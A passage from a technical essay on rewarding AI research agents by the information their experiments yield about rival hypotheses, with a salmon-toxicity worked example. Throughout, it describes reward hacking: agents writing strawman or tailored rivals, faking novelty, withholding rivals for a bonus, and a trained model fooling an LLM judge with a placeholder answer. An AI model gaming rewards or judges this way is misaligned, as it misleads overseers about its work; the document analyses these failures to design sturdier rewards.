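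*LLM-AutoSciLab* instead uses programs for much of the comparison between hypotheses. A small model keeps producing candidates, which the system groups by type of mechanism, until the mix of types stops changing. A larger model then chooses a main hypothesis and alternatives. While confidence in the main hypothesis is low, the system runs experiments for which these hypotheses predict different results. After each result, a program refits the candidates and repeats the fit on random resamples of the data to check whether the answer is stable. Once confidence is high enough, the system switches to experiments that refine the details of the favoured mechanism.

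| Benchmark and measure | LLM-AutoSciLab | Strongest other method | GPT-4o-mini alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered physical laws, correct equation | 67.6% | 24.5% | 6.5% |
| Enzyme reactions, correct equation | 35.1% | 31.6% | 0% |
| Gene networks, whole network correct | 31.1% | 6.7% | 0% |

The strongest competing methods needed two to five times as many experiments to match *LLM-AutoSciLab*. Its main model was also GPT-4o-mini, so the surrounding system made a large difference. This seems to conflict with the finding that scaffolds barely matter, but the scaffolds that Ríos-García and colleagues compared relied on the model to interpret each result. In *LLM-AutoSciLab*, a program fits the candidates to the data regardless of how the model interprets the results.

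Generating hypotheses may well help when a fixed set lacks the answer. The enzyme benchmark seems to provide the best evidence for this, but its comparison on hard tasks is too small to show it. *LLM-AutoSciLab* recovered 42.9 per cent of the equations on those tasks, while Bayesian experimental design with a fixed class of candidates recovered none. Judging by the reported averages, however, the Bayesian method ran on only three hard tasks and LLM-AutoSciLab on 21. A method that succeeds 42.9 per cent of the time would fail three times in a row almost one time in five. On the easy and medium tasks together, the Bayesian method recovered 12 of 35 equations and LLM-AutoSciLab 11 of 36.

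The approach also works only if a program can calculate what every candidate predicts. A program can do this for the equations and gene networks in these simulated benchmarks, but not for hypotheses written in prose.

### Who should write the rivals?

The agent has the most information about its own question, but it also has the most to gain from writing weak rivals, because it gets credit for refuting whatever it writes. In Twenty Questions, training on a fixed list usually did better than methods that relied on the model's own hypotheses.

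A separate copy of the same model removes the incentive to write weak rivals only if the developers freeze it. If they train both copies on the agent's reward, weak rivals raise the reward for both. A frozen copy still overlooks the same kinds of explanations as the agent. If the agent rarely thinks of explanations with an extra step, its copy will rarely supply them. The copy should at least work from the evidence and a neutral restatement of the leading hypothesis, without the agent's arguments for it.

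A different model may miss different hypotheses. Bao and colleagues found no evidence that models from the same company propose more similar ideas than models from different companies, so switching companies alone may add little variety. Using a reasoning model seems to matter more, because the reasoning models differed from one another and from the non-reasoning models.

Rivals must be screened for seriousness, whoever writes them, and if a language model does the screening, a trained agent can learn to fool it. In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to propose research ideas, rewarding it when a judge model decided that its idea matched the abstract of a published paper on the same question. During training, the model produced ideas that were excessively long, vague, or specific but irrelevant. In one case, it wrote the placeholder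 "... the answer part ..." instead of an idea. The judge, which could see the abstract, filled in the missing idea in its own reasoning, found that this matched the abstract, and gave the reward.

Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty prompting strategies for the judge and compared designs on 177 examples labelled by seven experts. A judge that called a model once had a precision of 0.85, so 15 per cent of the ideas it rewarded were not real matches. In the final design, two copies of a model analyse and debate each idea, and a third decides. Its precision was 1.00, but its recall was only 0.30, so it rejected seven in ten real matches. The researchers chose the design using examples from their own training runs, so the judge may do worse against new tricks.

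This is some evidence that copies of one model can correct each other when they have different roles, though it concerns judging ideas, not writing rivals. A judge of rivals with the same error rates would reject strawmen, but it would also reject most serious rivals. If it accepted each serious rival with an independent probability of 0.3, a model would have to write seven to have a better than 90 per cent chance of having at least one accepted. On an open question, the judge would also have no published answer to compare the rivals with.

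Language models can be poor judges of plausibility. Bao and colleagues asked three of them to rate hypotheses that scientists had also rated, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' on novelty, feasibility or probability of being true. A model they trained on biologists' ratings did better. In 67 per cent of cases, it picked whichever of two hypotheses a biologist considered more probable. Developers would probably do better to judge a rival hypothesis by how well its stated predictions match past results than by a model's opinion of it.

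Developers could also reverse the agent's incentive by rewarding a second model when the rival hypothesis it writes survives an experiment. *HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a partly similar system, in which a generator writes hypotheses and a discriminator scores them on seven qualities. A hypothesis scores zero if it is unfalsifiable, contradicts established theory or cannot be checked against data. Another model turns the feedback into written advice for the generator. The discriminator acts only as a critic, since it writes no rival hypotheses and is not rewarded when a hypothesis survives an experiment.

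Rewarding survival would encourage strong rivals, but also vague ones. Suppose a rival survives until the evidence favours the leading hypothesis over it by at least 10 to 1, and every experiment gives a result that had a probability of 0.9 under the leading hypothesis. A bold rival under which each result had a probability of 0.1 is eliminated after two experiments. "Some unknown factor is responsible", under which every result has a probability of 0.5, is eliminated after four, and a reworded copy of the leading hypothesis is never eliminated.

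A developer could exclude vague rivals and copies by requiring that at least one available experiment clearly separate each rival from the leading hypothesis. If 6PPD and its ozone product are equally likely, experiment 2 is worth 0.53 bits. It is worth only 0.15 bits when the alternative is the unknown factor, and nothing when the alternative is a reworded copy. A threshold of 0.3 bits would admit only the ozone product. The second model should earn nothing until the agent has run an experiment that clearly separates the two hypotheses, since a rival can survive just because nobody has tested it.

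None of this work compares the four kinds of author on the same questions. A developer could do so using the chemistry benchmark by Kuroki and colleagues. Each author would receive the measurements and a wrong leading hypothesis, and the developer would count how often it proposes the true mechanism. Models may reproduce the benchmark's published mechanisms from their training data, so the test would be fairer with altered mechanisms, like the altered physical laws in other benchmarks.

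## When should credit move from the bank to generated rivals?

Credit can move as the evidence changes if the scorer puts bank entries and generated rivals in one set and weights them by how well they fit the evidence. A generated rival then gains influence as the bank entries lose support. Switching from the bank to generated rivals when some condition is met, or mixing two separate credits, gives an agent more to gain from a false claim of novelty or a weak rival. No published system appears to have trained a research agent under any of the four rules, so as rewards they are all still proposals.

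To compare the rules, suppose it is 2019 in the salmon example. The leading hypothesis L is 6PPD, the bank holds metals (B1) and hydrocarbons (B2), and a language model has just written R, the ozone product. Alternatively, suppose the model has written a strawman S, that traffic noise kills the salmon. S predicts that fish in a quiet tank will survive regardless of what is in the water, so the probability of "yes" under S is 0.1 in both experiments. The tests with collected runoff already count against S, so suppose it fits the evidence 50 times worse than L.

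### Four rules for sharing credit

One rule is to drop the bank once the novelty check flags L as new, and to give L and the generated rival equal weight. With R as the rival, experiment 1 scores 0 bits and experiment 2 scores 0.53 bits, which is the right order. With S as the rival, both experiments score 0.53 bits. Repeating the 2015 test with real runoff would also score 0.53 bits, because L predicts that the fish will die and S predicts that they will survive. But the result of that test is already known.

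Since the flag frees the agent from being scored against the bank, the agent gains by disguising an old hypothesis as new. Flagging can also do harm when the agent is honest. In the 2011 case, it would have made the scorer drop two rivals that were still plausible and stop rewarding experiment 1 just when it was most useful, unless someone had written the same two rivals again.

A scorer that switches to generated rivals only when the bank has no live rival keeps the bank in 2011 and drops it in 2019, as it should. The agent gains nothing by claiming novelty, and a strawman earns nothing while the bank still has a live rival. After the switch, though, S earns 0.53 bits if the scorer weights it equally with L.

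The switch is also abrupt. If all four hypotheses start out equally plausible and the stated factor is ten, the bank entries stay live until the fish have died in two runs of experiment 1. After the first run, repeating experiment 1 would score 0.33 bits and experiment 2 would score zero. After the second, the scorer switches to the generated rivals and experiment 2 scores 0.53 bits, although it was worth just as much before. One live rival in the bank is enough to keep out a generated rival that would make a different experiment worthwhile. An agent could also bring the switch forward by adding details to L that make the old results look almost certain.

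**Mixing two credits.** Here the scorer calculates one credit over L and the bank and another over L and the generated rivals, then combines them:

credit(x) = (1 − w) × bank credit(x) + w × generated credit(x),

where w is the probability of the catch-all (that no listed hypothesis is true). With fixed weights in the bank and R as the generated rival, the credits are:

- Experiment 1: (1 − w) × 0.531 + w × 0 = 0.531 × (1 − w)
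- Experiment 2: (1 − w) × 0 + w × 0.531 = 0.531 × w

Experiment 2 overtakes experiment 1 only when w exceeds one half. If w is 0.39, the illustrative value of the catch-all for a new hypothesis, experiment 1 gets 0.32 bits and experiment 2 gets 0.21, so the order is still wrong. Updating the bank's weights reduces experiment 1's bank credit to 0.092 bits, and experiment 2 then overtakes it when w exceeds about 0.15.

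An agent's gain from claiming novelty depends on how the developers set w. If they use Dellsén's formula, w should be higher for a new hypothesis, because fewer people have looked for rivals to it. With the earlier illustrative figures, w is about 0.14 after a thorough search for rivals and 0.39 after a poor one. A successful claim of novelty would therefore raise the credit for testing an equally weighted strawman from 0.08 to 0.21 bits.

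**One combined set, weighted by fit.** The scorer gives every hypothesis a weight in proportion to the probability it assigned to the results so far. With R in the set, the credits then equal the experiments' real values, 0.05 bits for experiment 1 and 0.53 for experiment 2. A novelty flag has no effect on the calculation. The weights also remove most of the reward for a strawman, as a comparison of L and S alone shows for experiment 2:

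- Equal weights: p(yes) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The entropy is 1 bit, and the credit is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.
- Weights of 50 to 1: p(yes) = 0.980 × 0.9 + 0.020 × 0.1 = 0.884. The entropy is 0.517 bits, and the credit is 0.517 − 0.469 = 0.048 bits.

| Rule | Experiment 1, with R | Experiment 2, with R | Gain from claiming novelty | Experiment 2, with strawman S instead | Published test |
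|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch on a novelty flag | 0 | 0.53 | Escapes the bank, even a good one | 0.53 | None (proposal) |
| Switch when the bank has no live rival | 0 | 0.53 | None | 0.53 after the switch, 0 before | None (proposal) |
| Mix by the catch-all's probability (w = 0.39, fixed weights) | 0.32 | 0.21 | Raises w, and with it the credit for a strawman | 0.21 | None (proposal) |
| One combined set, weighted by fit | 0.05 | 0.53 | None | 0.05 | Only for choosing experiments, in simulations |

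The credits are in bits. Developers could also weight the generated rivals by fit under the first three rules, which would cut the reward for S to 0.05 bits or less. The live-rival rule would then be a reasonable second choice after the combined set, under which a single result near the threshold could not change the reward as abruptly.

Murphy's Model Discovery Agent comes closest to testing the combined set, because it chooses experiments using a single pool of textbook mechanisms and generated proposals, weighted by the data. But no part of the system was rewarded for its choice of experiment, so there was no incentive to generate weak rivals.

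The closest training experiment is ASIG, from *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. It filters out any of the model's own candidate answers that contradict earlier replies and weights the rest equally, which is a crude form of weighting by fit. A 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate, and a 14-billion-parameter model improved by 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. However, the reward also included points for guessing the answer, and the paper leaves separating the two effects to future work.

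Kriz and colleagues trained their own version of ASIG without those points. The trained model did no better than the untrained one when both asked questions without reasoning first, although it improved substantially when allowed to reason. Information gain over a model's own hypotheses may therefore be a weak training signal by itself, but this evidence comes from one comparison in a guessing game without a bank.

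### Rivals tailored to the evidence

A serious weakness of the combined set is that a rival can fit all the past data and still be absurd. Suppose a model writes T: water that runs off a road retains a vibration from the traffic, worn tyres carry it too, and the vibration kills the fish. T explains why real runoff kills salmon and artificial storm water does not. It fits the evidence as well as 6PPD does, so the scorer gives the two equal weight. The agent can then earn 0.53 bits by leaving runoff in a soundproof room overnight to let the vibration fade, and adding fish to the water the next day. L predicts the fish will die and T predicts they will survive, but no biologist would bother to run the experiment.

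Scoring therefore has to combine fit with some measure of how plausible a rival was before the evidence. For equations, Murphy offers an optional penalty that multiplies a model's starting weight by e^(−λC), where C is the model's number of free parameters and λ sets the penalty's strength. With λ at 1, three extra parameters cut the starting weight by a factor of 20. By default λ is zero, so all models start with equal weight. A penalty like this is hard to apply to hypotheses written in prose. T is a short, simple claim that is implausible because it conflicts with everything else known about water.

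Language models' opinions of plausibility are a poor substitute, as the previous section's evidence showed. A human reviewer could do better, and the developers could send them only the rivals that change which experiment scores highest.

#### Predictions registered in advance

The scorer could also require each rival's author to register its predictions before an experiment. If T gives the fish a 0.9 probability of surviving and they die, the odds against T become 9 to 1. Repeating the soundproof-room experiment then scores 0.21 bits, and a third run scores 0.03. Registration therefore limits the credit available from each tailored rival, but an agent could still collect 0.77 bits from this absurd one and then write another.

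*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) discusses a related problem in studies of how AI agents behave. Critics say preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. The paper argues that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because researchers can keep trying set-ups until one works, and readers will never see the rest. Researchers can also manipulate preregistration by running the experiment first. In the paper's template, they therefore disclose how many prompt versions they explored, which models they tested, and whether early results influenced the final hypotheses. The equivalent for a research agent would be an automatic log of every rival it drafted and every simulation it ran before registering a prediction.

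Some agents already write down what they expect. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) describe a data-analysis agent that records the expected effect before each analysis and compares it with the result. They call the comparison a heuristic, not a calibrated statistical test. On 40 tasks, a language-model judge preferred the system's claims to those of the closest competitor 31 times, but this result doesn't isolate the effect of the written expectations from the rest of the system. The agent in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* faced a stricter check. After forming a rule about which crystal structures a simulation would favour, it had to predict the structures of compounds it had not yet examined.

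#### Independent authors and a cap

Having someone other than the agent write the rivals removes the motive to write weak ones, but any author who sees the results can still tailor a rival to them. The developers could show the author only half of the past results and use the other half to calculate the rival's weight. This would catch a rival with an exception for each awkward result, but not T, which would correctly predict that the runoff in the hidden tests killed the fish. It would also fail if the author was a language model that had been exposed to reports of the hidden results.

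A cap on the starting weight of generated rivals would guard against T, but it would also limit R. If generated rivals can start with at most 0.2 of the total weight, and the other hypotheses keep the proportions that the evidence supports, experiment 2 scores 0.36 bits with R in the set and experiment 1 scores 0.07. With a cap of 0.05, the scores are 0.12 and 0.09. The experiments stay in the right order as long as R has more weight than the two bank entries together, which have about 0.04. The cap can therefore be low when the bank is very stale.

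The cap should apply only to the starting weight, so that a rival's weight can rise when it predicts results correctly. If R starts at 0.05 and the fish survive experiment 2, Bayes' rule raises its weight to 0.32. If the fish keep dying, combining the same cap with registered predictions reduces the amount an agent can earn from T from 0.77 bits to about 0.13. Using both looks like the best protection for the combined set, though it would need testing against an agent that tries to get around it.

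### When neither source has a live rival

Sometimes the bank has no live rival and every generated one either fits the evidence badly or makes the same predictions as the leading hypothesis. If a thorough search has found no rival, the agent should get little credit and move on. Otherwise, the developers could reward the agent for finding one, delay the credit until they update the bank, or use a reward that does not depend on rivals.

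#### Paying for a new rival

Yu and colleagues offer a model for the first option in EpiCompass, a program that guides a research agent. It defines the gain from each step as the sum of two parts:

total gain = gain in beliefs about existing hypotheses + gain in exploration.

Exploration includes recognising a gap in the current explanations or narrowing down possible mechanisms. When the agent needs a new hypothesis, it writes four, and the language model chooses the most promising one on both counts. The model makes this choice qualitatively, so the formula does not produce a number that a developer could use directly as a reward.

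With a small Google model, EpiCompass recovered 60.9 per cent of altered physical laws, compared with 46.6 per cent for a simple agent. EpiCompass values exploration, but it improved exploration less than belief revision. The share of runs in which the agent refused to revise a belief despite conflicting evidence fell from 15.7 to 9.5 per cent, while the share in which it searched too narrowly fell only from 16.9 to 14.8 per cent, a difference of about five of the 243 runs.

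A developer could instead give the agent a bonus for proposing a rival, equal to the increase in the credit of the best available experiment once the rival joins the set. In the salmon example, the best experiment without R is experiment 1, worth 0.09 bits with updated weights. With R at full weight, experiment 2 is worth 0.53 bits, so the bonus is 0.44 bits. The traffic-noise strawman would get about 0.04 bits, because it slightly raises the value of experiment 1. The absurd vibration theory would get as much or nearly as much as R, so the bonus needs the same cap and registered predictions as the combined set.

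An agent could exploit this proposed credit for finding a rival by holding back one it had already thought of. It could name 6PPD as its leading hypothesis, wait for the scorer to report that no live rival exists, and then present the ozone product as a new discovery. Giving the credit to a separate model would avoid this, as would giving the agent the same credit for a rival it lists at the start.

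#### Holding the credit

Under delayed credit, the developers record the experiment, its result and the current weights, but score it only after updating the bank. If the agent runs experiment 2 in 2019 and a 2020 discovery adds the ozone product to the bank, the scorer then returns to the 2019 evidence, gives L and R equal weight, and awards 0.53 bits for experiment 2 and 0.05 for experiment 1. The scorer must leave out everything learned since 2019, because using the 2020 weights, when the evidence already favoured the ozone product, would undervalue an experiment that was informative at the time.

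The credit is hard to manipulate because the agent can't easily control what other scientists publish. But it may arrive years later or never, and the model that ran the experiment may no longer be in use. Recording the delayed credit as a temporary zero can also distort training. If half of a GRPO group runs experiment 2 and temporarily scores zero, while the other half runs experiment 1 and scores 0.09 bits, training makes experiment 2 less likely. Developers should hold the whole group back from training instead.

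Developers could avoid the wait by using historical questions. They could give an agent only the salmon literature up to 2015 and score its experiments against a bank from 2020, which would contain rivals the agent could not look up. The experiments would need known results or a good simulator, and the agent's model must not have learned the answer in training. That last condition is hard to meet for a discovery as well known as 6PPD-quinone. For less famous disputes, this method may be the most practical form of delayed credit.

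### Rewards that need no rival

The simplest reward that doesn't require a rival is surprisal, which is −log₂ p bits for a result to which a model gave probability p, so less probable results earn more. In the salmon example, L and the bank entries all give survival in experiment 2 a probability of 0.1, so the agent would earn 3.3 bits if the fish survived, even if nobody had thought of the ozone product. Someone who knew about R would expect the agent to earn an average of 1.7 bits from experiment 2 and 0.5 from experiment 1, so surprisal ranks the two experiments correctly even though R is not in the set.

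Surprisal also rewards noise. An agent that kept tossing a coin would score 1 bit per toss forever, twice what it could expect from experiment 1. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) describes an alternative called learning progress, which rewards a result only to the extent that learning from it improves the model's predictions, so coin tosses score nothing. A third option is to reward the change in the agent's beliefs about which possible world it is in, but this requires calculating over all those worlds, which is usually infeasible.

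#### AutoDiscovery and Bayesian surprise

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that calculation by assessing one hypothesis at a time. The system receives a dataset without a research question, proposes hypotheses, and tests them by analysing the data. It prompts a language model several times to judge whether a hypothesis is true, both before the test and after showing the model the result. The reward depends on Bayesian surprise, which measures how far the model's distribution of beliefs moves between the two rounds. The hypothesis counts as surprising only if the average belief crosses 50 per cent.

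Suppose the model outputs "true" eight times out of ten before the test and once out of ten afterwards. The system starts with one imaginary vote each way and adds the votes from both rounds, so the average belief falls from 9/12, or 75 per cent, to 10/22, or 45 per cent, which counts as a surprise. If the model had output "true" three times afterwards, the average would be 12/22, or 55 per cent, and the system would record no surprise.

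AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 per cent more surprising hypotheses than other search methods that used the same reward, with a budget of 500 hypotheses on each of 21 datasets. People with advanced science degrees agreed that 67 per cent of its surprising results were surprising. When the system searched for hypotheses that the language model called surprising, interesting or useful, they agreed with between 11 and 21 per cent of the model's judgements. The reward therefore seems to capture something that asking a model directly does not. However, AutoDiscovery used the reward to guide a search, not to train the model.

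The system can reward the same discovery repeatedly because it asks the model for its first belief without mentioning earlier findings. A result that follows from those findings can therefore still look surprising. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking, and the number of surprises fell by a net 37.5 per cent. Experts in neuroscience and social science judged that earlier findings already substantially implied 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in one field and 8 of 32 in the other.

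When the system used the corrected surprise as its reward, it found almost exactly as many genuine surprises as before. The number rose, by about 31 per cent on average across five datasets, only when the system also filtered out hypotheses that earlier findings already bore on and favoured those least like anything tested. Changing the reward alone may therefore fail to repair an agent's behaviour, although training might respond differently from a search.

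Bayesian surprise also depends on what one language model expected, so a result can score as surprising even if specialists have known it for years. If an agent supplied its own prior belief during training, it could overstate its confidence in a hypothesis it expected to fail and be rewarded when the hypothesis failed. To prevent this, a separate, frozen model would have to supply the beliefs from both before and after the experiment.

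#### The falsification-first proposal

*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) proposes judging agents' work by how hard the agents search for ways a claim could fail. The standard applies to claims based on existing data rather than new experiments. Each claim would come with alternative explanations and the results of checks that should refute it if it is wrong. Fa and Culjak argue that researchers used to skip such checks because they took too long, and that this excuse is gone now that agents can run them with almost no effort. They address the proposal to researchers, reviewers and publishers, so using it as a training reward would extend it.

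Two agents analysed the same American health survey in a demonstration of how easily agents can produce whatever result someone wants. One had to find that people with more vitamin D were less depressed, and the other had to find no relationship. Both succeeded with defensible methods. The first found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for each additional 10 units of vitamin D, or 0.0045 points per unit. The second agent's 95 per cent interval ran from 0.0050 points lower to 0.0060 points higher per unit. That interval includes the first agent's estimate, so the results are compatible even though the two reports would give readers opposite impressions. The demonstration therefore supports the worry about selective analysis less strongly than it seems to, and it does not test the proposed standard.

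POPPER, a 2025 system that Fa and Culjak discuss, repeatedly tries to falsify a hypothesis while limiting the risk of accepting a false one. They note that it has worked only with existing databases and can still mistake a statistical association for evidence of a mechanism. Yu and colleagues adapted it to simulated experiments. On the enzyme benchmark, it raised one small model's accuracy from 64.2 to 75.3 per cent but lowered another's from 87.7 to 70.4 per cent. On altered physical laws, it helped two of the three models and made no difference to the third.

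The hardest part of turning this standard into a reward is deciding what counts as a serious attempt at refutation. If an agent earns credit for every test its hypothesis survives, it will look for easy tests. Putting salmon in real runoff again could in principle refute the 6PPD hypothesis, but every plausible explanation predicts that the fish will die. Experiment 2 is a severe test because the fish might well survive if 6PPD is not the poison, and recognising this requires at least a rough idea of what else the poison could be. Rewarding refutations instead would encourage the agent to propose hypotheses that are easy to refute.

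*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* hints at this problem. Across three research questions, the evidence never overturned a hypothesis that the agent had initially given a probability above 0.7. The paper suggests that either the agent was confident only when confidence was warranted, or it did not test its favoured hypotheses severely enough. The record of its beliefs does not show which explanation is correct. A developer who rewards falsification should therefore have a separate model or a person choose some of the tests, particularly for the hypotheses in which the agent is most confident.
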